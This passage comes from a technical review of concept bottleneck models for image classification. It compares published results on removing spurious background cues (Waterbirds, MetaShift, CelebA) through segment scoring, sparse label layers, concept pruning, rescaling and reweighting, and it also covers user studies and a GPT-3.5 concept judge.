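The filter removed "a can" and four other concepts from the new model's list but kept "a kitchen", "a fridge" and "a counter". The model then detected "a counter" in every can opener it classified correctly, although this concept does not belong to the tool in any of the ways the paper describes. Kim and colleagues still include it among the concepts that match common visual attributes of the class.

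Correcting LLaVA's answers for two concepts, "wood material" and "knife-like shape", raised accuracy on the can openers without a can from 80.0% to 90.0%. The bottlenecks' results for this group are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the group has about 40 images and that the improvement comes from four of them.

### Scoring segments instead of whole images

A concept score for a whole image can mix the bird with its surroundings. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) try to separate them by first cutting the image into segments. Their model, SEG-MIL-CBM, uses CLIP to pick the 32 concepts that best match the image. Grounding DINO draws boxes around the things these concepts name, and the segmentation model SAM cuts them out. An encoder and a linear layer then give each segment i a list of concept scores z_i, trained to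 stay close to CLIP's scores for the same segment.

The total for class y is

s_y = Σ_i a_{i,y} (w_y · z_i + b_y),

where w_y holds the label-layer weights and b_y is a constant. The attention weights a_{i,y} come from a small network and sum to 1 for each class. (An optional factor adjusts for the size of the segment.) Suppose a picture of a duck on a lawn has two segments, and the duck contributes +3 to the waterbird class and the lawn −4. With equal attention, the waterbird total is −0.5. With 80% of the attention on the duck, it is 1.6.

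Besides Waterbirds, Eisenberg and colleagues tested the model on Pawrious, a dataset they made from computer-generated dogs in two classes, companion dogs and working dogs. In the training set, 90% of the companion dogs stand in snow and 90% of the working dogs stand in a jungle. The table gives worst-group accuracies. SALF-CBM is an earlier concept bottleneck model that computes concept scores for each cell of a grid over the image.

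| Model | Waterbirds | Pawrious |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.0% | 75.55% |
| Label-free CBM | 54.62% | 46.67% |
| PCBM | 57.89% | 19.26% |
| SALF-CBM | 65.11% | not tested |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | 72.00% | 87.41% |
| Group DRO | 86.0% | 86.67% |
| DFR | 92.9% | not tested |

SEG-MIL-CBM has the best worst-group accuracy of the concept bottleneck models on both datasets. It slightly outperforms Group DRO on Pawrious, but on Waterbirds it is 14 points behind Group DRO and 21 behind DFR.

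Eisenberg and colleagues then changed one component at a time on Waterbirds. The next table gives averages over three training runs, with standard deviations.

| Version | Worst group |
|---|---|
| Full model | 71.29% ± 1.26 |
| Attention computed from concept scores only | 72.17% ± 0.89 |
| No training to match CLIP's concept scores | 71.98% ± 0.59 |
| Equal attention to all segments | 66.50% ± 0.40 |
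| Whole image as the only segment | 68.69% ± 1.12 |

Dividing the image into parts adds only 2.6 points over using the whole image, and adds nothing without the learned attention. The whole-image version already scores 3.6 points higher than SALF-CBM, the best earlier bottleneck, so more than half of the lead over SALF-CBM comes from something other than dividing the image. Accuracy also stays the same when training no longer ties the concept scores to CLIP's, so the model's robustness doesn't depend on whether its scores still match the concepts they are named after.

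The researchers also tested how much the model still uses the background by hiding everything outside the segments in 1,000 test images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%, while accuracy on each of the two groups with typical backgrounds fell by about nine points. The background had been helping the model classify typical images and hurting its accuracy on unusual ones. When the researchers hid the segments instead, the model usually chose the class that matches the background, correctly classifying 97.3% of waterbirds on water and 34.5% of waterbirds on land. This result is less informative, because with the bird hidden, the model has little besides the background to use.

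### Why the numbers are hard to compare

PCBM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 31.6% in one paper and 57.89% in the other, although both research teams ran the original code. This 26-point difference is larger than most differences between methods. The choice of CLIP encoder and concept list may explain it. The two papers' results for Label-free CBM differ by at most half a point.

The result for ordinary training also varies, from 60.0% in Eisenberg and colleagues' table to 72.6% in Kim and colleagues'. SEG-MIL-CBM clearly improves on the first figure but is no better than the second. Such differences can easily arise from training settings. In the DFR experiments, an ordinary network's worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% when only the learning rate, the penalty on squared weights, the batch size and the random cropping of training images changed.

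Part of this variation comes from how group labels were used. Kim and colleagues stopped training every model at the point where worst-group accuracy on the validation images was highest. Eisenberg and colleagues also used validation group labels to choose settings for SEG-MIL-CBM and SALF-CBM. But the 60.0% for ordinary training comes from a network that Sagawa and colleagues trained to the end with standard settings, and models chosen for their worst-group accuracy have an advantage over that network.

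Even the average accuracies are not directly comparable. In Eisenberg and colleagues' paper, SEG-MIL-CBM averages 85.73% on Waterbirds and ordinary training averages 97.3%. The 97.3% weights the groups by their shares of the skewed training set, while the 85.73% appears to come from the more balanced test set, so the gap probably overstates how much accuracy is lost in exchange for robustness. The paper lists all four group accuracies for the version with attention computed from concept scores, and weighting them by the training shares gives an average of about 95%.

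None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a sparse label layer. PCBM and Label-free CBM have sparse layers, but neither paper compares them with dense layers on the same concept scores. The LLaVA-labeled bottleneck has no linear label layer. Eisenberg and colleagues varied an L1 penalty on SEG-MIL-CBM's label layer, but only on CUB's ordinary photographs, where accuracy fell close to chance with about five concepts.

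Their version of SALF-CBM comes closer. They fitted its label layer with GLM-SAGA and chose the penalty strength that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the validation images. That strength was 0.00001, too weak to remove any but the least useful concepts. This may mean that a stronger penalty didn't help the worst group, but it is only one selected value.

### Three, five or ten concepts on Waterbirds

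Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing sparsity itself in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*. They computed CLIP scores for 533 concepts on Waterbirds and trained linear label layers with PCBM's elastic net, changing only the penalty strength to reach an NEC of 3, 5 or 10. The concept list comes from *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), which tests removing concepts that people or a language model flag as spurious.

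They also trained their own model, HCBM, on the same scores. It replaces each weight with a curve, so a concept's contribution can rise steeply once its score passes some level and then flatten out. The table gives the average of the two classes' accuracies.

| NEC | Sparse linear layer | HCBM |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54.2% | 69.2% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 67.7% |
| 10 | 67.8% | 70.4% |

Because the test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, this average equals the average over the four groups. Worst-group accuracy can't exceed the average, so the linear layer with three concepts gets at most 54.2% on its worst group. A model that used only the background would average 50%.

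The linear layer became less accurate on the balanced test images as it became sparser, whereas its accuracy should have risen if sparsity removed the reliance on backgrounds. But the background may not be the cause of the drop. A strong L1 penalty also shrinks the remaining weights, and with 77% landbirds in the training data, a model with very small weights calls almost every bird a landbird, which would also give an average accuracy of about 50%. HCBM's accuracy hardly changes with the number of concepts, which suggests that having few concepts doesn't in itself lower accuracy.

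Bénard and colleagues also tested whether a sparse layer selects clean concept scores over degraded ones. They added a degraded copy of every score, made by capping the highest fifth of its values and adding random noise. On Waterbirds, at an NEC of 5, 78% of the concepts selected by the linear layer were degraded copies, compared with none for HCBM. Their explanation is that the true relation between scores and classes is nonlinear, so a linear layer combines correlated scores to approximate it.

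Refitting the linear layer on its three selected concepts without a penalty would show whether the shrunken weights caused the low accuracy. Measuring accuracy for each of the four groups would show whether the remaining errors depend on the background.

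## Deleting concepts known to be spurious

The models compared so far kept every concept that training selected. Someone who knows that a concept is spurious can instead set its weight to zero after training, which is called pruning. Pruning takes seconds and requires no new images. In published experiments, its effect ranges from a gain of more than 20 points on the worst group to a complete collapse.

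### Tables without dogs

Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran a controlled test on ten MetaShift scenarios in which the object that appears with a class changes between training and testing. For example, when tables appeared with dogs in training and with cats in testing, the researchers pruned only the weight connecting the concept "dog" to the class "table".

Pruning a large positive weight puts the class at a disadvantage, because its total falls while the totals of the other classes stay the same. To make up for this, the researchers also tried rescaling the class's remaining positive weights:

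w̃_i = w_i (1 + ‖w_P‖₁ / ‖w_R‖₁),

where w_P contains the pruned weights, w_R contains the remaining ones, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. If "table" had weights of 1.5 on "dog", 1.0 on "wood" and 0.5 on "legs", pruning "dog" would leave a sum of 1.5. The factor would then be 2, and the new weights of 2.0 and 1.0 would restore the original sum of 3.

The next table gives the average accuracy on the class whose companion changed. For comparison, the last column gives the accuracy of models fine-tuned on images from the test domain.

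| Model | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.750 | 0.859 |
| PCBM-h | 0.657 | 0.672 | 0.713 | 0.861 |

Pruning with rescaling achieves almost half the gain of fine-tuning without using any test-domain data. Pruning alone has little effect. In the per-scenario results, it raised PCBM's accuracy in five scenarios, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in three. Most of the gain came from cars, where accuracy rose from 62% to 76%; the other nine scenarios gained about half a percentage point on average. The per-scenario results average 0.677 after pruning, slightly below the reported 0.686. With rescaling, eight scenarios improved and none got worse.

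Some of the gain from rescaling may come from the model choosing "table" more often, whether or not it is right, because larger weights raise the "table" total on other images too. Accuracy on tables alone would not show how often the model mislabels other images as tables. In one scenario, the rescaled model recognized 78% of the tables and the fine-tuned model 72%, which would be surprising if rescaling only removed a misleading cue.

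PCBM-h gained less from both edits, because its residual path can still use the dog after the concept "dog" has lost its weight.

In this experiment, Yuksekgonul and colleagues learned the concepts from labeled images rather than text, and the encoder was an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. A "dog" direction learned this way has at least been fitted to separate dogs from other things, unlike the text embedding of "dog". They pruned text concepts only in a separate study, where people chose which concepts to delete.

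### The same shifts with ten concepts per class

Bénard and colleagues repeated six of these scenarios with sparser models, at an NEC of 10. They pruned the spurious concepts without rescaling and measured accuracy over all five classes. The linear model's average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 78.1%, while that of HCBM, which replaces each weight with a curve, fell only from 84.8% to 83.1%.

Pruning hurt the linear model most in the two scenarios with beds, lowering its accuracy by about 14 points in each. When the beds appeared with cats in training and with dogs in testing, pruning "cat" lowered the linear model's accuracy on beds from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on the other four classes stayed the same or improved slightly. For the same shift, pruning raised PCBM's accuracy on beds from 68% to 70%.

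Bénard and colleagues conclude that the linear model had relied entirely on the cat, but before the edit it recognized 78% of the beds in the test photographs, which showed dogs. The "cat" score must therefore have contributed to the "bed" total even without a cat in the picture, perhaps because it also responds to dogs or bedrooms. Deleting the concept removed this contribution, and the remaining concepts had too little weight to replace it.

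PCBM's label layer probably had more non-zero weights left after the deletion. Its number of non-zero weights on MetaShift is unknown, but Bénard and colleagues cite a reproduction study that found about 50 per class in PCBM's CIFAR-10 model. The contrast between the two experiments resembles the two-concept example, in which a strong L1 penalty left the bird part with no weight, so deleting the background reduced accuracy to chance. The contrast is only suggestive, because the experiments probably also used different encoders.

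A further test on CIFAR-10 shows how much a sparse linear layer can depend on concepts that look irrelevant. At an NEC of 10, the researchers found 13 positive concepts that clearly did not belong to their classes, such as "horse's foot" for frogs. Setting these to zero lowered the linear model's accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%. HCBM had five such concepts, and deleting them lowered its accuracy by about one point. The test images have no misleading backgrounds, so these drops measure how much each model depends on the concepts, not how robust it is.

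### Five concepts per class on Waterbirds

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, report a more successful deletion. Their model, DN-CBM, finds its concepts with a sparse autoencoder and names them afterwards. The autoencoder turns a CLIP image embedding a into a longer list of activations z = max(0, W_E a), most of them zero, and rebuilds the embedding as W_D z. Training minimizes

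‖W_D z − a‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the L1 term keeps the number of active entries low. Each of the 8,192 entries has its own direction in the embedding space. It gets the name of whichever of 20,000 common English words has the text embedding closest to that direction. The activations then serve as concept scores.

The researchers tested deletion on Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird is on its usual background. They trained a label layer with an L1 penalty and kept only the five largest weights for each class. The landbird concepts were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic", and the waterbird concepts were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". They sorted these by hand into bird and non-bird concepts, and deleted one set or the other. The table gives accuracies in percent.

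| Concepts kept | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 98.6 | 71.3 | 93.3 | 57.5 |
| Bird concepts only | 96.8 | 86.6 | 91.4 | 71.3 |
| Other concepts only | 95.0 | 28.5 | 85.8 | 28.8 |

Deleting the non-bird concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points and lowered accuracy in each of the typical groups by less than two points. As expected, deleting the bird concepts instead left a model whose predictions mostly followed the background.

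This model probably avoided collapse because each class still had two or three bird concepts with large weights, and because the label layer has no constant term that could favor one class once the evidence shrinks. But the remaining concepts are kinds of bird rather than features like webbed feet, so they do little to explain why a bird counts as a waterbird. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the coarse vocabulary and to the general-purpose images they used to train the autoencoder.

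### Deleting weights or retraining on a shorter list

Bénard and colleagues ran a similar test on the standard version of Waterbirds at an NEC of 10, using CLIP's scores for text concepts. They compared setting the unwanted weights to zero with retraining the model on only the selected concepts that describe birds. For HCBM, the bird concepts were "hooked seabird beak", "duck-like body", "gull-like body" and "tree-clinging-like body". They counted the rest as background, including "harbor", "lake" and "sea" but also textures such as "lacelike".

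The paper names each edit after the concepts that the model keeps, so its results for "bird-related concepts" come from models whose background concepts were deleted. The next table gives these results in percent.

| Model | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, unedited | 99.7 | 61.2 | 88.3 | 22.1 |
| Linear, background weights deleted | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
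| Linear, retrained on bird concepts | 99.6 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 35.2 |
| HCBM, unedited | 99.6 | 58.0 | 89.3 | 34.9 |
| HCBM, background weights deleted | 100.0 | 97.7 | 36.1 | 11.7 |
| HCBM, retrained on bird concepts | 98.9 | 68.1 | 82.7 | 41.3 |

Before editing, the linear model's errors depend heavily on the background, even with only ten concepts per class. The averages for these models did not show this.

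The second row of the table can hardly be right as printed. A model with these accuracies would classify every bird by its background, which is implausible after it has lost every background concept. The paper's text describes a model with no useful signal left, which would put all birds in one class. If that class were landbirds, the model would get 100% on both landbird groups and 0% on both waterbird groups. Overall accuracy would be 50% with either set of values, so two entries may have been swapped. HCBM's results support this explanation, because it also classified most birds as landbirds after the deletion. Worst-group accuracy is 0% under both readings.

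When the same kind of layer was retrained on only the bird concepts, it reached 35.2% on its worst group, 13 points more than before any edit. This shows that the concept scores contained useful information about the birds, and that the linear model collapsed because its original layer had given that information too little weight.

HCBM had a different problem after the deletion, a loss of balance between the classes. It could still distinguish the birds to some extent, since it classified 36% of waterbirds on water as waterbirds, compared with only 2% of landbirds on water. Bénard and colleagues describe the edited models as badly calibrated. A different constant term might have recovered some of the accuracy without full retraining.

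They also conclude that bird-related concepts are enough for robust classification under this shift. The figures support only the weaker claim that retraining on bird concepts helps, because the better of the two models still misclassifies more than half of the waterbirds on land.

### Deletion with automatic rescaling

Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, build the rescaling into the model. They replace the linear label layer with two layers. The first combines the CLIP concept scores into eight intermediate values, called nodes, and the second combines the nodes into class scores. Each combination is a Choquet integral, a kind of weighted average that also takes pairs of inputs into account:

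C(u) = Σ_j a_j u_j + Σ_{j<l} [b_{jl} min(u_j, u_l) + c_{jl} max(u_j, u_l)].

Here u contains the concept scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights a, b and c are never negative and sum to 1. The minimum is high only if both concepts score high, and the maximum is high if either one does.

To delete a concept, the method sets all first-layer weights that involve it to zero and rescales each node's remaining weights to sum to 1. Suppose a node has a weight of 0.5 on "sea", 0.1 on the minimum of "sea" and "webbed feet", 0.3 on "webbed feet" and 0.1 on "long neck". Deleting "sea" removes the first two weights, and the last two grow to 0.75 and 0.25.

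The researchers used 57 concepts for Waterbirds, nine of which counted as spurious: "green", "sea", "river", "lake", "grass", "rocks", "trees", "sky" and "blue". They also tested the method on CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the spurious cue is gender. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the spread between runs.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
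| Unedited model | 46.5 ± 2.9 | 23.9 ± 2.7 |
| Spurious concepts left out before training | 60.3 ± 3.5 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Spurious concepts deleted after training | 68.3 ± 10.1 | 37.8 ± 12.0 |
| DFR | 53.2 ± 8.8 | 37.9 ± 2.9 |
| Group DRO | 67.3 ± 9.5 | 47.2 ± 3.2 |

Deletion raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by almost 22 points, the largest gain in any of these experiments. Average accuracy also rose, from 84.6% to 89.5%. But with a spread of ten points, a single edited model could easily do worse than one trained without the spurious concepts. Kazmierczak and colleagues treat deleting the concepts and training without them as comparable.

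The paper attributes the large spread to the small size of the worst group. That is unlikely to be the main reason, because the unedited model has the same worst group and a spread of only 2.9 points. The deletion itself seems to add the variation. If a node depends almost entirely on background concepts, deleting them greatly enlarges the small weights that remain. The paper also proves, for a single layer, that training changes each weight in proportion to its current size, so weights that become small early hardly change afterwards. The remaining weights may therefore be partly due to chance.

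The paper's claim that deletion performs on par with methods that require group labels or retraining holds only for its own versions of those methods. The published results for Group DRO and DFR are 86% to 93%, far above the 67.3% and 53.2% in the table. The choice of encoder does not explain such a large difference, since DFR also did well with an encoder never trained on Waterbirds, and a variant of DFR did well with CLIP.

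Kazmierczak and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy or say how they trained the two baselines. One clue is that they describe both as methods that retrain the last layer on group-balanced data. This is correct for DFR, but Sagawa and colleagues used Group DRO to train a whole network. If the baselines were fitted on top of a small concept bottleneck, they would have had far less information than in the original experiments. The edited model is about 20 points behind the published results.

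### Editing the description of the image

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* makes an edit possible at an earlier stage. It writes each image embedding as a sum of a few text embeddings and leaves the choice of classifier open. The vocabulary consists of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in image captions on the web. CLIP places images and texts in different regions of the embedding space, so the method first subtracts the average image embedding from the images and the average text embedding from the texts. It then looks for weights w that solve

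min ‖w‖₀ subject to w ≥ 0 and cos(z, Cw) ≥ 1 − ε,

where z is the centered image embedding, the columns of C are the centered text embeddings, and ‖w‖₀ is the number of non-zero weights. In practice, an L1 penalty takes the place of this count. The paper recommends about 10 to 30 concepts per image.

Such descriptions can reveal a spurious correlation before anyone trains a classifier. In CIFAR-100, which has a class for women, the descriptions showed that "woman" and "swimwear" are correlated, because many of the photographs show women in swimwear. Setting the weight of "swimwear" to zero in an image's description and rebuilding the embedding removes the concept for every class at once, whereas pruning a label layer affects one class at a time.

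The sum can also keep a cue out of other concepts. In the earlier duck example, the text embedding of "webbed feet" was 0.8 along the feet direction and 0.6 along the water direction. If the vocabulary also contains "water", with an embedding that points along the water direction, the best non-negative weights are as follows.

| Image | Similarity to "webbed feet" | Weight of "webbed feet" | Weight of "water" |
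|---|---|---|---|
| Duck by a lake | 1.4 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Duck on a lawn | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sparrow by a lake | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Sparrow on a lawn | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sparrow by the lake no longer gets any weight for webbed feet, because "water" accounts for the whole image. Deleting "water" after this step leaves weights that separate the ducks from the sparrows. Removing it from the vocabulary beforehand would be a mistake, because "webbed feet" would then be the only concept available and its weights would return to the similarities in the second column. Even when "water" is deleted afterward, some leakage remains, since the duck by the lake has a higher weight for webbed feet than the duck on the lawn.

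The example assumes that CLIP's embedding of an image is the sum of the embeddings of its contents, which is only roughly true. To test this, the researchers placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and compared the embedding of the combined image with the best weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings. The best weights were close to one half each, but the cosine similarity was only about 0.76 on ImageNet (an angle of about 40 degrees). A deleted concept may therefore leave traces that the sum does not capture.

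### What has to remain after a deletion

Pruning works only if other useful concepts already have enough weight to decide the class. DN-CBM met this condition, but the sparse linear model on Waterbirds did not. The sparsity penalty that makes a spurious concept easy to find can also remove the concepts that would have to replace it. Retraining the label layer on the remaining concepts is safer than pruning a very sparse layer. Retraining needs the training images again, but fitting a linear layer on stored concept scores takes little compute.

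Deletion works only if the remaining scores are also free of the deleted cue, which one can check by comparing accuracy for the same type of bird on land and water backgrounds. The retrained linear model used only concepts that describe birds, yet it was 42 points more accurate for waterbirds on water than on land, compared with 66 points before the edit. In DN-CBM, deletion reduced this difference from 36 points to 20. Rao and colleagues warn that correlations learned by CLIP probably persist in their concepts, and they show a concept named "plane" that is active for an airport terminal.

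Once every background concept has been deleted, any further improvement has to come from changing the scores. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested two existing methods that do this by removing spurious directions from CLIP's embedding space. The better one had a worst-group accuracy of 64.1% on Waterbirds but only 11.4% on CelebA, less than half that of the unedited concept model.

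## People and language models choosing which concepts to delete

In most of these experiments, researchers who knew the misleading cue in advance picked the concepts to delete. Outside a benchmark, someone has to recognize the cue by reading the label layer, and sparsity is meant to make that possible. Three studies asked people to do this. Deleting the concepts they chose clearly helped in one study and mostly did harm in the other two.

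### Thirty volunteers and ten concepts

Yuksekgonul and colleagues followed their controlled pruning test with a study in which 30 machine learning researchers and practitioners chose which concepts to delete. The study used nine MetaShift scenarios, each with five classes. In each scenario, one class always appeared with a particular concept in the training images but without it in the test images. For example, every training image of a keyboard also contained a cat. The models used the ResNet-50 version of CLIP and text concepts from ConceptNet.

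For each scenario, the screen listed the five classes and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. The volunteers did not know which companion was misleading. Their instructions were to improve accuracy on that class in the real world, with a suggestion to delete concepts that seemed completely unrelated to it. They saw the effect of their edits only after finishing all nine scenarios. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per scenario.

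The table gives the average accuracy on the affected class. Random deletion removed as many of the ten concepts as the volunteer did. Greedy deletion removed concepts one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most improved the test results. Fine-tuning used images from the test domain.

| Edit | PCBM | PCBM-h |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 0.642 |
| Random deletion | 0.604 | 0.622 |
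| Volunteers' deletion | 0.719 | 0.736 |
| Greedy deletion | 0.740 | 0.766 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.824 | 0.856 |

The volunteers beat random deletion by 11.5 points on PCBM, which is good evidence that they could spot harmful concepts by name. They came within about two points of a procedure that had access to the test results. All 30 volunteers improved average accuracy across the scenarios, 26 improved it in at least six scenarios, and eight improved it in all nine.

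The gains varied a great deal between scenarios. These are the results for PCBM:

| Class and companion in training | Unedited | Volunteers | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard, cat | 0.520 | 0.787 | 0.799 |
| Car, snow | 0.620 | 0.777 | 0.737 |
| Bed, cat | 0.700 | 0.813 | 0.804 |
| Bed, dog | 0.720 | 0.830 | 0.832 |
| Couch, cat | 0.680 | 0.751 | 0.882 |
| Pillow, clock | 0.740 | 0.811 | 0.799 |
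| Fork, tomato | 0.600 | 0.642 | 0.685 |
| Television, fireplace | 0.420 | 0.459 | 0.483 |
| Painting, lamp | 0.580 | 0.607 | 0.635 |

The volunteers gained 14 points on average when the companion was an animal or snow, compared with 4.5 points when it was one of the four household objects and foods. Greedy deletion also gained little in those four scenarios, so the main limit was probably how much any deletion from the list of ten could achieve, rather than the difficulty of recognizing that a fireplace is irrelevant to a television.

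The edits did not harm the other classes. Averaged over the nine scenarios, overall accuracy across the five classes rose from 80.3% to 82.2%, about as much as the affected class's gain alone would produce. Fine-tuning improved the affected class twice as much, but overall accuracy was only 79.9%, so the other classes must have lost accuracy.

### A reproduction with the opposite result

In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues repeated the main experiments on PCBM. They largely confirmed that the models keep the accuracy of the original network and do not need labeled concept images. They could not confirm the claim about editing. In their version of the controlled test, pruning the known spurious concept changed accuracy from 86.37% to 86.39%.

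They also ran their own user study, in which participants took about as long as the original volunteers (36.6 seconds), but their deletions lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 73.3%. Random deletion gave 74.1% and greedy deletion 74.7%. Because these three results are so close, the drop seems to come from deleting concepts, regardless of which ones people choose.

Rescaling might explain the difference between the two studies. In their controlled test, Yuksekgonul and colleagues got most of their gain by enlarging the remaining weights after a deletion, but they do not say whether they did so in the user study. They probably did, because deletion alone can lower the score of the correct class. CLIP usually gives a short text a positive score even when the image does not show what the text describes. Suppose the "keyboard" class has a weight of 2 on "cat" and 1 on "computer", and a photograph of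 a keyboard without a cat scores 0.15 on "cat" and 0.25 on "computer". The class total is 0.55. Deleting "cat" lowers it to 0.25, so the model becomes less likely to recognize the keyboard. Rescaling then triples the weight on "computer" and raises the total to 0.75.

If all the scores are positive, deleting positive weights without rescaling cannot improve accuracy on the edited class. The original study's gain of ten points is hard to explain without rescaling. The reproduction's losses would be expected if it left this step out. This is an inference from the numbers. Midavaine and colleagues mention missing details and code as obstacles.

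The two studies may also use different measures. The reproduction's starting accuracy of 82.2% is much closer to the original's accuracy on all five classes (80.3%) than to its accuracy on the affected class (62.0%). If the reproduction averaged over five equally large classes and only the edited class's accuracy changed, that class lost about 44 points.

### Six students on Waterbirds and MetaShift

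*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, by Eric Enouen and Sainyam Galhotra, presents CBDebug, a method that retrains the model after concepts are deleted. It uses the deleted concepts' scores to set the weight of each training image.

Six computer science graduate students marked the concepts they considered spurious. The instructions warned them about shortcuts, such as a model recognizing wolves by the snow around them. For the post-hoc models, the students saw every concept that the label layer used, roughly 10 to 30 in all. Ramaswamy (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, found in studies with people that explanations became much less useful beyond 32 concepts, so these lists were within that limit. Neither this study nor PCBM's included a dense label layer, so neither can show how much sparsity helped people. Wong and colleagues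 did compare sparse and dense layers in tests with crowdworkers, but the task was to predict a model's choices.

The full concept list for Waterbirds combined a general collection of scenery, textures and household objects with the bird attributes from CUB. The researchers added these attributes because earlier work had found no concept in the general collection that separated the two classes well. With only the general collection, users might have deleted everything the model had learned.

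Two students judged each trained model, and they often disagreed about the post-hoc models. Their average agreement on these was 51.4% for Waterbirds and 44.8% for MetaShift, compared with 97.9% and 82.4% for PIP-Net, a model whose concepts are image patches. People may find it easier to see that a patch shows bamboo than to decide whether a phrase such as "tree-clinging-like body" describes the bird or its perch.

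The table below shows worst-group accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs. For the post-hoc models, the researchers retrained only the label layer. The MetaShift version used here has indoor cats and outdoor dogs.

| Method | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 71.9 ± 2.7 |
| Deletion only | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 | 74.4 ± 2.2 |
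| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 | 72.5 ± 1.0 |
| Reweighting only | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 74.2 ± 4.8 |
| Full CBDebug | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 79.4 ± 4.3 |

Deletion alone lowered the worst-group accuracy of the post-hoc models by 12 points on Waterbirds and 11 on MetaShift. Its effect also varied widely between sessions, as the standard deviations show.

Ordinary retraining on Waterbirds repaired this damage and raised accuracy seven points above the original, but it also brought in new background concepts. The five highest-weighted concepts for landbirds included "forest" and "tree" before the edit, and "bamboo" after deletion and retraining. For waterbirds, "water" replaced "harbor" and "lake". The students could not reject these replacements, because a user sees only the concepts that the label layer currently uses. Someone therefore has to check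 the list again after retraining, though a short list is quick to check.

### Reweighting the training images

CBDebug deals with substitutes by changing the training data, so that backgrounds in general predict the class less well. It uses permutation weighting, an existing method from causal inference, in these steps:

1. Record each training image's scores v for the deleted concepts, such as "forest" and "lake", along with its class y.
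2. Copy this table and shuffle the classes at random among the images. In the shuffled copy, the scores no longer predict the class.
3. Train a classifier to distinguish shuffled rows from original ones. Its output η(y, v) is the estimated probability that a row comes from the shuffled copy.
4. Give each image the weight u = η(y, v) / (1 − η(y, v)).
5. Retrain the label layer without the deleted concepts, multiplying each image's loss by its weight.

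A waterbird with a high score for "forest" is rare in the original table and much more common in the shuffled one. If the classifier gives it a 0.9 probability of coming from the shuffled table, its weight is 9. A waterbird with a high score for "lake" might get a probability of 0.3 and a weight of 0.43. Enouen and Galhotra average the weights over five shuffles and use cross-validation so that no image's weight comes from a classifier trained on it.

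The formula has a simple meaning. With tables of equal size, a perfect classifier would output

η(y, v) = p(y) p(v) / (p(y) p(v) + p(y, v)),

which gives u = p(y) p(v) / p(y, v). The weight is how common a combination of class and scores would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it really is. If v identified the background perfectly, one could compute the ideal weights from the size of each group. In Waterbirds, 23% of the training images show waterbirds and 3,554 images have a land background. About 825 waterbirds would be on land if class and background were unrelated, but only 56 are, so the ideal weight is 14.7.

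The table compares the ideal weights with the average weights that the method assigned for one randomly selected user.

| Group | Training images | Ideal weight | Assigned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |

The assigned weights have the right pattern but only partly remove the correlation between background and class, reducing it from 0.87 to 0.47, presumably because the scores identify the background imperfectly. That reduction can be enough to change which concepts an L1 penalty keeps. With the same penalty strength as before, none of the full method's five highest-weighted concepts for each class described scenery. For waterbirds they were "duck-like body", "hooked seabird beak", "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape".

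Enouen and Galhotra describe these concepts as more robust. All of them name parts of a bird, but orange napes are hardly typical of gulls or albatrosses, so the scores may respond to something other than the named features. The model still misclassifies nearly half of its worst group, whereas Group DRO, which uses background labels, classifies at least 86% of that group correctly.

The full method also blends some images, mainly those with low weights, such as waterbirds on water, with generated pictures of a deleted concept, such as bamboo. Each blend is 75% original image and keeps the original's class label. The researchers added this step because reweighting can make training unstable when a few images get very large weights. On Waterbirds, reweighting alone did four points better than the full method, but runs varied by 15 or 16 points, so the difference means little. On MetaShift,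 the full method did two points better and its results varied slightly less.

Enouen and Galhotra also tested PIP-Net without human feedback, with an existing method, Learning from Failure, which estimates from the course of training which images break the pattern. That method reached 75.4% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. CBDebug reached 79.4%, so the students' choices may have added about four points.

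### A language model as the judge

The researchers then replaced the students with GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model now several generations old. Its prompt described the classification task and defined a concept as spurious if it was not a physical attribute of the object and might correlate with the label only because of dataset bias. The model judged each concept from its name and deleted more concepts on average than the students did.

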